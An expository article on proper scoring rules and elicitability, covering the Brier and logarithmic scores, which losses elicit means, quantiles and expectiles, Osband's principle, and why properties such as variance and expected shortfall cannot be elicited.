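# Which quantities proper scoring rules can elicit from a forecaster

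## Scores, beliefs and what it means to elicit a quantity

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome. Brier (1950) proposed the best-known one, for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have since used such rules when someone wants an honest opinion on an uncertain matter but cannot inspect that opinion directly. Elicitability theory studies which quantities a forecaster can be given a strict incentive to report truthfully through such a payment. These include the probability of rain and the average rainfall the forecaster expects, but exclude some equally ordinary quantities.

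Suppose that on Monday evening someone asks a forecaster about rain on Tuesday. The *outcome*, written Y, is the observation used to compute the forecaster's payment. Here Y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The *belief* is the probability distribution that the forecaster privately holds, say a 70% chance of rain. The *report* is what the forecaster states, which may differ from the belief. The *score* is the payment, which an announced formula computes from the report and the outcome. The asker never sees the belief, so the formula cannot use it, and the belief can affect the payment only through the report.

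One assumption does most of the work: the forecaster picks the report with the highest *expected* score, meaning the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by the probability that the forecaster gives it. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, put it in a single line of their model: the person reporting cares about expected payoffs. (A forecaster who dislikes risk, or who wants something besides the score, may behave differently.)

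A truthful report here is one that matches the forecaster's belief, even if that belief is inaccurate. Under a proper scoring rule, someone with a foolish belief still expects the best score from reporting it. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and found that the stated probabilities were somewhat related to how often it rained, but that the forecaster should adjust the scale. A scoring rule does not make that adjustment, though a run of poor scores might prompt the forecaster to make it.

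### A seven-in-ten chance of rain

Let the forecaster report a number r between 0 and 1, and let the reward be

1 − (r − y)²

where y is the value that Y turns out to have. This is the quadratic score, or Brier score, in its simplest form. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain faces these prospects:

| Report | Reward if it rains | Reward if it stays dry | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
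| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The honest report wins, and a line of algebra shows that it beats every other number too. If the believed probability is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which rearranges to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when r = p. The term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no report can lower it. With p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.79 minus the squared distance between the report and 0.7.

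The squaring matters because forecasters would gain by exaggerating if the asker instead paid 1 minus the plain distance between r and y. Our forecaster's expected reward would then be 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises all the way to r = 1. An honest report of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 would earn 0.70. Forecasters paid this way have an incentive to round their probabilities up to 1 or down to 0.

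Brier's version is a penalty that sums the squared errors over all weather categories, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. With two categories, it is twice the squared error above. In his example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the penalty is 0.19, which is an average reward of about 0.9 on the scale used here. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another and says 0.3 every time gets an average reward of 0.79, and one who says 0.2 every time gets 0.78. Brier thought a little experience with the score would soon convince forecasters that they fool only themselves by forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

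Authors disagree about whether higher scores should be better or worse. Brier counted penalties, as machine-learning researchers do when they speak of a loss. In what follows, a higher score is always better, and a minus sign turns a penalty into a score. The choice makes no substantive difference. The asker can also multiply a score by any positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. So 1 − (r − y)² and −(r − y)² create the same preferences among reports. If the gap between 0.79 and 0.75 seems too small to matter to the forecaster, multiplying the scores by 1,000 makes it 40. Azrieli and colleagues make the general point that once honesty is strictly better, rescaling can make the incentive as large as the asker likes.

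### The logarithmic score

The other classic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the report is a whole distribution q over the possible outcomes, the score is log q(y). Suppose the belief is p. The expected gain from reporting q in place of p is the sum, over outcomes y, of p(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]. Since log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the proof takes two lines:

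Σ p(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1]

= Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The sums run over the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible. The gain is never positive, and it is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every y. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a 2024 survey by Frongillo and Waggoner, gives the same argument in terms of information theory, where the expected loss from misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

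For the 70% forecaster, the expected logarithmic score (using natural logarithms) is about −0.61 for reporting 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because it gives no chance to a dry Tuesday, which the forecaster thinks is 30% likely. A report of 0.7 has the best expected score under both the quadratic and logarithmic rules, but 0.9 is worse than 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and equally bad under the quadratic one.

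A graph shows why both work. For a fixed report, the expected reward plotted against the forecaster's actual belief p is a straight line, since the two possible payments are fixed and only their weights change. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster's expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is a bowl-shaped curve. The line for a report of 0.9 touches this curve at p = 0.9, where both equal 0.91, and is below it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, for example, the line is at 0.75 and the curve at 0.79. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that honesty is strictly best exactly when two conditions hold. The honest forecaster's expected score must be a strictly convex function of the belief (a bowl with no straight stretches), and the expected payment for each report must form a line, or with more outcomes a plane, that touches the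 bowl from below at that report. There are infinitely many such rules because there are infinitely many suitable convex functions.

### Scoring a distribution and scoring a single number

A *scoring rule*, in the narrow sense, takes a reported distribution and an outcome and returns a reward. It is *proper* if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting their actual belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. A flat fee of 100 dollars, whatever the forecast and the outcome, is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same amount and the forecaster has no incentive to report honestly.

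Forecast users often want a single number rather than a whole distribution. A reservoir manager, for example, may want one figure for tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, and it matters a great deal whether that figure is the mean, the median or something else. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and three forecasters of it. One of them, the statistician, knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This happened because the best forecast under absolute error is the median, the value with half the probability on either side of it, and the prices were so skewed that the median lay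 well below the mean. Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and then score it by an arbitrary measure. Whoever requests the forecast should either announce the score beforehand or name the quantity wanted and use a score that suits it.

A *property* is a quantity computed from a distribution, such as its mean, median or most likely value. Statisticians call this a "functional". A *scoring function* takes a single reported value r and an outcome y and returns a reward, called the score. It *elicits* a property if, whatever distribution the forecaster believes, the property's value for that distribution is the only report with the highest expected score. Gneiting calls such a function "strictly consistent". A property is *elicitable* if at least one scoring function elicits it. For example, the mean is elicitable because the score −(r − y)² elicits it.

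"Whatever the forecaster believes" always means any belief within some agreed class of distributions. The class matters, for example, if a belief is so spread out that its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. Every report then has infinite expected squared error, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the mean to any other number. Gneiting therefore says that squared error singles out the mean only among distributions with a finite second moment (the expected value of Y²). This problem doesn't arise when outcomes have a limited range.

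Scoring rules and scoring functions are easy to confuse, and Gneiting complains that the earlier literature did so. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 10 millimetres of rain will fall tomorrow, and another thinks 0 and 20 millimetres are equally likely. Under the logarithmic score, a scoring rule that evaluates a full distribution, the two should give different reports. Under −(r − y)², a scoring function that evaluates a single number, both should report 10. Someone who sees only that number can't tell the two beliefs apart, but doesn't need to if only the mean matters. The two beliefs lie in the same *level set* of the mean, the set of all distributions that share one value of it.

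One can turn a scoring function for the mean into a scoring rule by asking for a full distribution and scoring only its mean. Gneiting shows that the resulting rule is proper, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who is certain of the outcome could report a spread-out distribution with the same mean and get the same score.

The rain example doesn't show any of this because its outcome is yes or no. When Y can only be 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of rain, and that one number determines the entire distribution. The quadratic score on r is therefore both a strictly proper scoring rule and a scoring function for the mean.

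### From weather verification to "elicitable"

Brier saw that the grades weather services gave their forecasters could lead to "hedging" or "playing the system", where a forecaster predicts something other than what he thinks will happen. He noted that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to analyse the weather. He wanted a grade that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and believed that probability forecasts made one possible. The Weather Bureau section that first tried his score, on six-hour rain forecasts, met some criticism. Brier attributed this partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952.

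Leonard Savage, a statistician who held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, gave the subject its general mathematical form in a 1971 paper. Sono's (2006) *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* ("On Section 10 of Mr Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities") quotes long passages from the paper's closing section. In that section, Savage names Brier's article as the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules and lists people whose opinions one might want to elicit: the weatherman, the doctor, the lawyer, and the geologist asked about oil at the bottom of a deep hole. He also notes that an ideal respondent gives the same answer under every proper scoring rule, even when the payments are tiny, so any reason to prefer one rule must come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal.

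Savage's mathematics dealt with probabilities and expected values. Kent Osband extended it to properties in general in his 1985 PhD thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. Gneiting calls the thesis "fundamental yet unpublished work", and later researchers named one of its results after Osband, as in the title of *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015). *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) instead traces the concept to *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*, an article that Osband published with Stefan Reichelstein, also in 1985. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008. According to Finocchiaro and Frongillo, in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Real Properties*, Lambert and his co-authors worked independently of Osband and rediscovered several of his results. Gneiting's paper, which circulated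 from 2009 and was published in 2011, then brought the idea to a wide audience in statistics and finance.

### Facts that come to light and facts that do not

A forecast of rain on Tuesday can be scored because by Wednesday everyone knows whether it rained. Many of the opinions people seek from experts can't be checked this way. Suppose a patient with a bad cough asks Savage's doctor whether the cough will be gone by Friday, and whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. On Friday the patient can say whether the cough has gone, and the doctor's payment can depend on the answer. But if nobody takes a swab, no observation ever settles the cause, even though the doctor may hold a firm opinion on it and may have relied on that opinion to predict the recovery. The cause is a *hidden fact*, meaning something the asker cares about that is not part of the scored outcome. The doctor's belief covers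 both the cause and the recovery, but the payment can depend only on the report and on how the patient is on Friday. Which parts of a forecaster's belief can such a payment elicit?

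## Means, quantiles and other quantities a score can elicit

Even in the simplest case, where the forecast is about an outcome that the asker will eventually see and can base payment on, the payment formula determines which number an honest forecaster should give. In Gneiting's simulation, three forecasters predict an asset's daily price, which is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance, σ², changes daily. It equals 0.05 plus three-quarters of the previous day's variance plus a fifth of the previous day's price, so the price averages 1 in the long run. The statistician knows σ² each day and reports it, because the mean of the squared draw equals the variance. The optimist always reports 5, and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The pessimist scored better than the statistician on absolute error.

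Gneiting compared them on four common error measures. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the miss by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. He then added "Mr. Bayes", who knows exactly what the statistician knows but gives whichever report has the lowest expected error under the measure in use. These are the average errors, so smaller is better:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
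|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The optimist beats the statistician on relative error because relative error divides by the forecast, and the optimist's forecast is high. Whenever the price is below 5, the optimist's relative error is at most 1. The pessimist divides by 0.05, a twentieth of the average price, and gets an error of about 19. Absolute percentage error favors low forecasts instead. It divides by the price, which is often very close to zero, so forecasts that are too high get very large errors.

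The two constant forecasters know nothing about the day's price. They win because a different property of the distribution minimises each measure's expected error, and a constant can happen to be closer to that property than the true mean is. Mr. Bayes reports σ² under squared error and 0.455σ² under absolute error. (Half the draws from a bell curve are within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 0.6745² is 0.455, so this is the median price.) Under relative error he reports 2.366σ². Under absolute percentage error he reports 0.0000000001, which is off by almost 100% every day, but everyone else's average error is thousands of times larger. He has the lowest error in every column, tied with the statistician under squared error, where both report σ².

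### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's rainfall has a 40% chance of being 0 millimetres, a 40% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 30. The mean is 8 and the median is 5.

Take squared error first, with a minus sign. Write m for the mean and split the miss into two parts, r − Y = (r − m) + (m − Y). Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(r − m)(m − Y), whose expected value is zero because Y is equal to m on average. What remains is

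E[−(r − Y)²] = −E[(m − Y)²] − (r − m)²

where E stands for the forecaster's expected value. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is largest at r = m. The rain forecaster's expected score is −126 for reporting 8 and −135 for reporting 5, and the gap of 9 is the squared distance between the two reports.

For absolute error, imagine raising the report slightly, by an amount d. If the outcome is above the report, the miss shrinks by d. If the outcome is at or below the report, the miss grows by d. The expected score therefore changes by about

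d × [P(Y > r) − P(Y ≤ r)].

Raising the report increases the expected score as long as more than half the probability is above it, so the expected score is highest at the median. Between 0 and 5 millimetres, each extra millimetre adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the rain forecaster's expected score, and beyond 5 each one subtracts 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The expected score is −8 at a report of 0, −7 at 5 and −8.8 at the mean. The median would still be 5 if the heavy-rain outcome were 300 millimetres instead of 30, because that outcome's effect on the best report depends on its probability and not on its size.

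Penalizing overestimates and underestimates at different rates moves the best report from the median to another quantile. The α-quantile is the value with probability α at or below it, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Suppose the forecaster loses α for each unit by which the outcome Y exceeds the report r, and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the report then reduces the expected loss at rate α P(Y > r) and increases it at rate (1 − α) P(Y ≤ r). The net reduction is α − P(Y ≤ r), which reaches zero at the α-quantile. Machine-learning researchers call this the pinball loss. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of an internet provider that promises no interruption longer than a minute on at least 99% of days. The provider wants the 0.99-quantile of each day's longest interruption, so the loss per minute should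 be 99 times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high.

If a forecaster puts half the probability at or below one value, half at or above a higher value, and none between them, every number between the two values is a median and earns the same expected score. To say that a score elicits "the" median or "the" quantile is therefore to assume that the forecaster's beliefs have only one.

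### The full families

Squared error is one of infinitely many scores that elicit the mean. Take any strictly convex function φ (a bowl), write φ′ for its slope, and pay

S(r, y) = φ(r) + φ′(r)(y − r) − φ(y).

The first two terms are the height, at y, of the tangent to φ at r. Because the tangent is a straight line, its average height over the forecaster's possible outcomes is its height at the mean m, φ(r) + φ′(r)(m − r). The tangent lies below φ everywhere except at r, so this average is less than φ(m) unless r = m. The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is highest when r = m. With φ(x) = x², the score is −(r − y)².

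Savage proved in 1971 that no other scores elicit the mean, provided that the score is smooth in the report and reaches its maximum of zero when the report equals the outcome. Statisticians call these Bregman functions. Squared error is the only one, up to a constant multiple, that depends only on the difference between report and outcome. The QLIKE score, a popular alternative for positive quantities such as market volatility, depends only on the ratio y/r. It comes from φ(x) = −log x, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) sets out.

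A forecaster who knows the mean should report it under all of these scores, but the scores can rank two mistaken forecasters differently. Suppose the true mean is 10, one forecaster says 5 and another says 16. Under squared error, the forecast of 5 is better, because misreporting adds 25 to its expected loss, against 36 for the forecast of 16. Under QLIKE, the forecast of 16 is better, with an added loss of about 0.09 against 0.31, because 16 is off by a factor of only 1.6 and 5 by a factor of two.

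For quantiles, the full family replaces distances between r and y with distances between g(r) and g(y), where g is any strictly increasing function. The forecaster loses α[g(y) − g(r)] if the outcome is above the report and (1 − α)[g(r) − g(y)] otherwise. These are the generalised piecewise linear functions, which Thomson characterised in 1979 and Saerens (2000) derived again for training statistical models. They still elicit the quantile because a quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes, which an increasing function preserves. If g is bounded, the expected score is finite for every belief, so quantiles can be elicited even for beliefs that have no finite mean.

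Both results ruling out other scores hold only if the class of possible beliefs is rich enough. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022) point out in *Characterizing M-estimators* that if every possible belief is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so scores from either family elicit both.

### Weighted scores, ratios and expectiles

A multiplier that depends on the outcome, unlike a fixed positive one, usually changes the best report. Suppose the reservoir manager cares more about accuracy on wet days and so multiplies the squared-error score by the rainfall y. The best report is then E[Y²]/E[Y], which for our rain forecaster is 23.75 millimetres, almost three times the mean. Gneiting proves the general rule that a score weighted by w(y) elicits the same property of a reweighted distribution, whose probabilities are proportional to the original ones times w(y). In the rain example, the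 reweighted distribution gives no rain a 0% chance, 5 millimetres a 25% chance and 30 millimetres a 75% chance, so its mean is 23.75 millimetres.

This also explains the odd results for relative error. The relative error of a report r equals the outcome y times the distance between 1/y and 1/r, so it is an absolute error on the reciprocal scale, weighted by y. It therefore elicits the median of the distribution reweighted by y, which is the source of the 2.366σ². Absolute percentage error has weight 1/y, which gives small outcomes more weight.

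The quantity E[Y²]/E[Y] is a ratio of two expected values. All such ratios are elicitable if the denominator is an average of something that is always positive. For a ratio E[n(Y)]/E[d(Y)], one suitable score is

r·n(y) − ½r²·d(y).

The score's expected value is a parabola in r that peaks at the ratio. The mean is the special case where n(y) = y and d(y) = 1.

Expectiles, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, are to the mean what quantiles are to the median. The score is again minus the squared error, but multiplied by τ when the outcome is above the report and by 1 − τ when it is below. The best report depends on the expected distances of the outcome above and below it, rather than on the probabilities alone. For the rain forecaster, the 0.8-expectile is 16.25 millimetres, because rainfall falls short of that amount by 11 millimetres in expectation, four times the 2.75 millimetres by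 which it exceeds it. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, so the expectile is the mean. Expectiles have attracted attention in finance because Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues showed in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (2014) that they are the only elicitable risk measures that are also "coherent", meaning that they satisfy a standard list of conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk.

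### Identification functions

Each slope argument above uses an *identification function* for the property, which is a function V(r, y) of the report r and the outcome y whose expected value is zero exactly when r is the property's value. For the mean, V(r, y) = r − y, since E[r − Y] = 0 exactly when r = E[Y].

| Property | Identification function V(r, y) | Value for the rain forecaster |
|---|---|---|
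| Mean | r − y | 8 |
| α-quantile | 1 − α if y ≤ r, and −α if y > r | 5 for α = 0.5 |
| τ-expectile | 2(1 − τ)(r − y) if y ≤ r, and 2τ(r − y) if y > r | 16.25 for τ = 0.8 |
| Ratio E[n(Y)]/E[d(Y)] | r·d(y) − n(y) | 23.75 for E[Y²]/E[Y] |

The quantile row applies only when the forecaster's belief gives no single value positive probability. Our rain forecaster's belief puts all its probability on single values, so the expected value of V jumps from −0.1 to 0.3 at the median and is never zero.

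Identification functions are also useful on their own, for checking a forecaster in absolute terms. An average score of −126 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of it is due to the weather and how much to the forecaster. But an average of r − y well above zero over several hundred days means the forecasts are too high. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, likewise describe identification functions as indicators of over- or underestimation. They also point out that the overall average can be close to zero when a predictor is too low for one group of cases and too high for the rest. A stricter test requires the average to be zero within each group and at each forecast value. They show that, under mild conditions, predictors for a continuous property can be made to pass this test if and only if the property is elicitable.

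### Osband's principle

Osband's principle uses one identification function for a property to derive the general form of every smooth score that elicits it. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains the intuition that the slope of the expected score and the expected identification function are both zero at the best report, so one ought to be a multiple of the other.

Suppose S(r, y) elicits the mean, and write S′ for its slope as the report changes. Consider a forecaster who thinks only two outcomes are possible, a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Let x = pa + (1 − p)b be the mean. Reporting x has to be best, so the expected score is flat there:

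p S′(x, a) + (1 − p) S′(x, b) = 0.

The definition of the mean gives an equation of the same shape:

p(x − a) + (1 − p)(x − b) = 0.

Both equations put the same ratio, −(1 − p)/p, between the term for a and the term for b. It follows that

S′(x, a)/(x − a) = S′(x, b)/(x − b).

Now keep x fixed and vary the outcomes. For any a below x and any b above it, some p makes x the mean, so the equality holds for all such pairs. The fraction must then be the same for every outcome and can depend only on x. Call it −h(x). This gives

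S′(x, y) = h(x)(y − x).

The function h can't be negative anywhere, or x would be a worst report instead of a best one. To recover the score from its slope, choose a function φ whose second derivative is h. φ is convex because h is never negative. The expression φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x) has slope φ″(x)(y − x) in x, the same as S, so S must equal that expression plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Scores of this form make up the Bregman family, and setting h(x) = 2 gives squared error. Gneiting notes that Savage had essentially used this argument for the mean, with x − y as the identification function, well before Osband generalized it.

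The construction also runs forwards. Take an identification function whose expected value is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low, multiply it by any positive weight w(t), and add up the results over all values t up to the report:

S(r, y) = −∫ w(t) V(t, y) dt, from a fixed starting point to r.

Steinwart and colleagues prove that this works under mild technical conditions. For the mean, suppose someone offers the forecaster w(t) shares at every price t. Each share pays the outcome y tomorrow, and reporting r means buying every share priced up to r. Purchases below the mean have an expected profit and purchases above it an expected loss, so the forecaster should stop at the mean. For the median, the forecaster accepts even-money bets that the outcome will exceed t, at rising thresholds t, and should stop when the chance of winning falls to a half, which happens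 at the median. *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* (2025) similarly builds scores as mixtures of elementary losses, one for each threshold.

The shares also show that, of two reports on the same side of the true value, the one closer to it has the higher expected score. If the mean is 8, a forecaster who stops buying at 6 has made more good purchases than one who stops at 4. This property is useful when the forecaster has only a rough idea of the right answer.

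### Changing the scale of the report

A bookmaker may prefer odds to probabilities. If a forecaster reports odds o for rain, the asker can convert them back to a probability, o/(1 + o), and apply the quadratic score:

1 − (o/(1 + o) − y)².

If S(r, y) elicits a property, then S(g⁻¹(r), y) elicits g of that property, where g is any one-to-one function and g⁻¹ is its inverse. Each new report gets the same score as the corresponding old report, so the best new report is g applied to the best old one. For example, if g converts probabilities to odds, someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain does best to report odds of 7/3. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, state that a property is elicitable if and only if its one-to-one transformation is.

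Transforming the outcome as well as the prediction can change which quantity a score elicits. Environmental scientists often compare the logarithm of a prediction with the logarithm of the observation because their data are highly skewed. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that squared error on logarithms elicits the geometric mean, exp(E[log Y]), instead of the mean. If a river's flow is equally likely to be 1 or 100 units, the mean is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. Someone who took logarithms only to reduce the influence of large errors would therefore elicit about a fifth of the mean. This can't happen with medians, because taking logarithms keeps the outcomes in the same order.

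### Name the quantity or disclose the score

Gneiting therefore recommends that the asker name the property or disclose the score in advance. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed that people asked only to "predict" something may report a mean, a median or some other feature of their beliefs, and nobody can tell which. Forecasters who know the score can work out the best report for it, as Mr. Bayes did. An asker who names the property instead must choose a score from the family that elicits it.

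Gneiting cites three surveys of firms, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error to score forecasts. Suppose a shop's forecaster thinks demand tomorrow is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 100 units. The mean is about 43 and the median is 20, but the report with the lowest expected percentage error is 10. A shop that rewarded forecasters for low percentage error and ordered stock to match their forecasts would tend to run out.

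Scoring a single forecast by several measures doesn't help if they elicit different properties. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls minimising both impossible, because no single estimate is generally best for both. For forecasting competitions with several measures, he recommends letting entrants submit a separate number for each.

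### The loss decides what a trained model learns

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting its parameters to minimise the average loss over a set of examples. The derivations above still apply, with frequencies in the data replacing the forecaster's probabilities, so the choice of loss determines which quantity the model estimates. Suppose the data are five days with 0, 0, 5, 5 and 30 millimetres of rain, and the model can only output one constant. Minimising squared loss gives 8, the mean, while minimising absolute loss gives 5, the median.

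Real models also receive inputs, such as air pressure, and give a different output for each. The loss then determines which *conditional* statistic the model learns, that is, which property of the outcome's distribution given the input. As Frongillo and Waggoner explain, ordinary least-squares regression fits the conditional mean because squared error elicits the mean, and absolute loss gives median regression because it elicits the median. Saerens had earlier derived conditions on the loss under which a trained model's output approximates the conditional mean, a conditional quantile or the conditional geometric mean. Logarithmic loss, which developers use to train classifiers and language models, leads the model towards conditional probabilities.

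This requires plentiful data and a parameter setting that produces the right statistic for every input. If the true relationship is curved and the model can only fit straight lines, even two losses from the Bregman family can lead to different lines, because they rank errors differently, as squared error and QLIKE did for the forecasts of 5 and 16.

scikit-learn's guide turns all this into standard advice: decide which property the application needs, choose a loss that elicits it, and use that loss both to train the model and to evaluate it. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) gives a similar instruction for estimating the parameters of a correctly specified model.

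Dimitriadis and colleagues prove a converse. Under assumptions about how varied the possible data are, a loss can reliably recover a conditional property only if the property's true value is always among the reports that minimize expected loss. This kind of training therefore can't reliably recover a property that no score can elicit, at least as a single output. scikit-learn's table of properties and losses includes one such property, the most likely value of a real-valued outcome, and its loss entry reads "no consistent one exists".

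## Quantities that cannot be elicited as a single number

No score elicits the most likely value of a real-valued outcome, the variance, or expected shortfall (a measure of financial risk that is popular in bank regulation). A short argument about mixtures of beliefs, which goes back to Osband's 1985 thesis, rules out the variance and expected shortfall. It does not rule out the most likely value, which needs a different proof.

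### Mixtures of beliefs

Suppose two forecasters hold different beliefs P and Q about the same outcome, and some property has the same value t under both. A third forecaster thinks a coin toss will decide whether the outcome follows P or Q. This belief is a *mixture* with weight λ on P and 1 − λ on Q (λ is a half if the coin is fair). By Osband's theorem, if the property is elicitable, it must also have the value t under the mixture.

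To prove it, take a score S that elicits the property. The mixture simply averages the two sets of probabilities, so it averages the expected scores too. For every report r,

E_mix[S(r, Y)] = λ E_P[S(r, Y)] + (1 − λ) E_Q[S(r, Y)].

The report t has a strictly higher expected score than any other report under both P and Q, so it also has a strictly higher weighted average of the two expected scores. This makes t the only best report for the third forecaster, and because S elicits the property, t is the property's value under the mixture. The level sets of an elicitable property are therefore *convex*, meaning that each one contains every mixture of its members.

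A forecaster who is certain that Y will be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one who is certain that Y will be 1. If some score elicited the variance, then by the result above, 0 would also be the best report for a forecaster who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely. But that forecaster's variance is 0.25. Since the proof assumed nothing about the score's formula, no score can elicit the variance.

The argument above requires that the forecaster might hold any of the three beliefs. If the asker already knows that the forecaster's mean is m, the variance is the expected value of (Y − m)², and the score −(r − (y − m)²)² elicits it. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, describe this as conditional elicitability, meaning that the variance is elicitable given the mean.

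Expected shortfall at the 10% level is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. Suppose one bank is certain to lose $10 million, so its expected shortfall is $10 million. A second bank has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $20 million. It loses $20 million in half of its worst 10% of cases and nothing in the other half, so its expected shortfall is also $10 million. An even mixture of the two loss distributions has a 2.5% chance of a $20 million loss and a 50% chance of a $10 million loss. Its worst 10% of cases therefore include 2.5 percentage points at $20 million and 7.5 at $10 million, which average $12.5 million. Because mixing two distributions with the same expected shortfall can change its value, its level sets aren't convex, so expected shortfall isn't elicitable.

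### A triangle of beliefs

One can draw all this when there are three possible outcomes. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) uses −1, 0 and 1. Every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one outcome: −1 at the bottom left, 1 at the bottom right and 0 at the top. A point's horizontal position gives the mean, and its height gives the probability of 0.

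The level sets of the mean are vertical lines, so any mixture of two beliefs on the same line is also on that line, as the theorem requires. The variance equals 1 minus the height minus the square of the mean, so the beliefs with a given variance form an arch, highest in the middle. Mixtures of two beliefs on the arch lie on the straight line between them, which runs below the arch, where the variance is larger. The level set for a variance of zero is just the three corners.

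The square of the mean cannot be elicited as a single number either. Its level set for the value 0.25 contains the beliefs with a mean of −0.5 or 0.5, but not mixtures of the two kinds, whose means lie in between. This is harmless because the asker can elicit the mean and square it.

### When convex level sets are enough

The converse of Osband's theorem is the claim that every property with convex level sets is elicitable. Steinwart and colleagues prove this for real-valued properties under two main conditions, when the possible beliefs are all the bounded probability densities on a suitable outcome space. First, the property must be continuous, meaning that small changes in the belief change its value only slightly. Second, it must not be locally constant, meaning that every belief has others near it with a higher value and others with a lower one, except at the ends of the property's range.

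The proof builds an identification function for the property and then a score. For each value t, the beliefs for which the property is below t form a convex set, and so do those for which it is above t. A flat boundary separates the two sets, and its equation is linear in the belief, so it has the form E[V(t, Y)] = 0, as an identification function requires. Adding up these functions over t gives the score. Lambert had published a similar theorem in 2012, but Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in its proof for the case of infinitely many outcomes. Lambert constructed the boundary for each t separately and had not shown that the resulting functions could be added up over t. Steinwart and colleagues needed a different, longer argument to show this.

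A property with only a few possible values, such as "rain" or "snow", must meet a stronger condition than convexity. According to the abstract of a theory seminar at Caltech, for a finite list of outcomes, such a property can be elicited if and only if its level sets form a *power diagram*. In a power diagram, each possible answer has a point c and a weight w, and each belief p belongs to the answer for which the squared distance from p to c, minus w, is smallest. When all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the answer whose point is nearest.

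A little algebra shows where the distances come from. The quantity to minimise is

|p − c|² − w = |p|² − 2c·p + |c|² − w.

The term |p|² is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining terms are linear in p, as an expected score is. The answer with the smallest value is therefore the one with the highest expected score, when each answer scores 2c(y) − |c|² + w under outcome y. Here c(y) is the coordinate of c for that outcome.

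A property can have convex level sets even though no score elicits it. Suppose tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, and the forecaster should answer "dry" if a dry day has at least a 50% chance, and otherwise name the likelier of rain and snow. In the triangle of beliefs, a horizontal line cuts off the "dry" region at the top and a vertical line splits the rest into "rain" and "snow" regions, so all three regions are convex.

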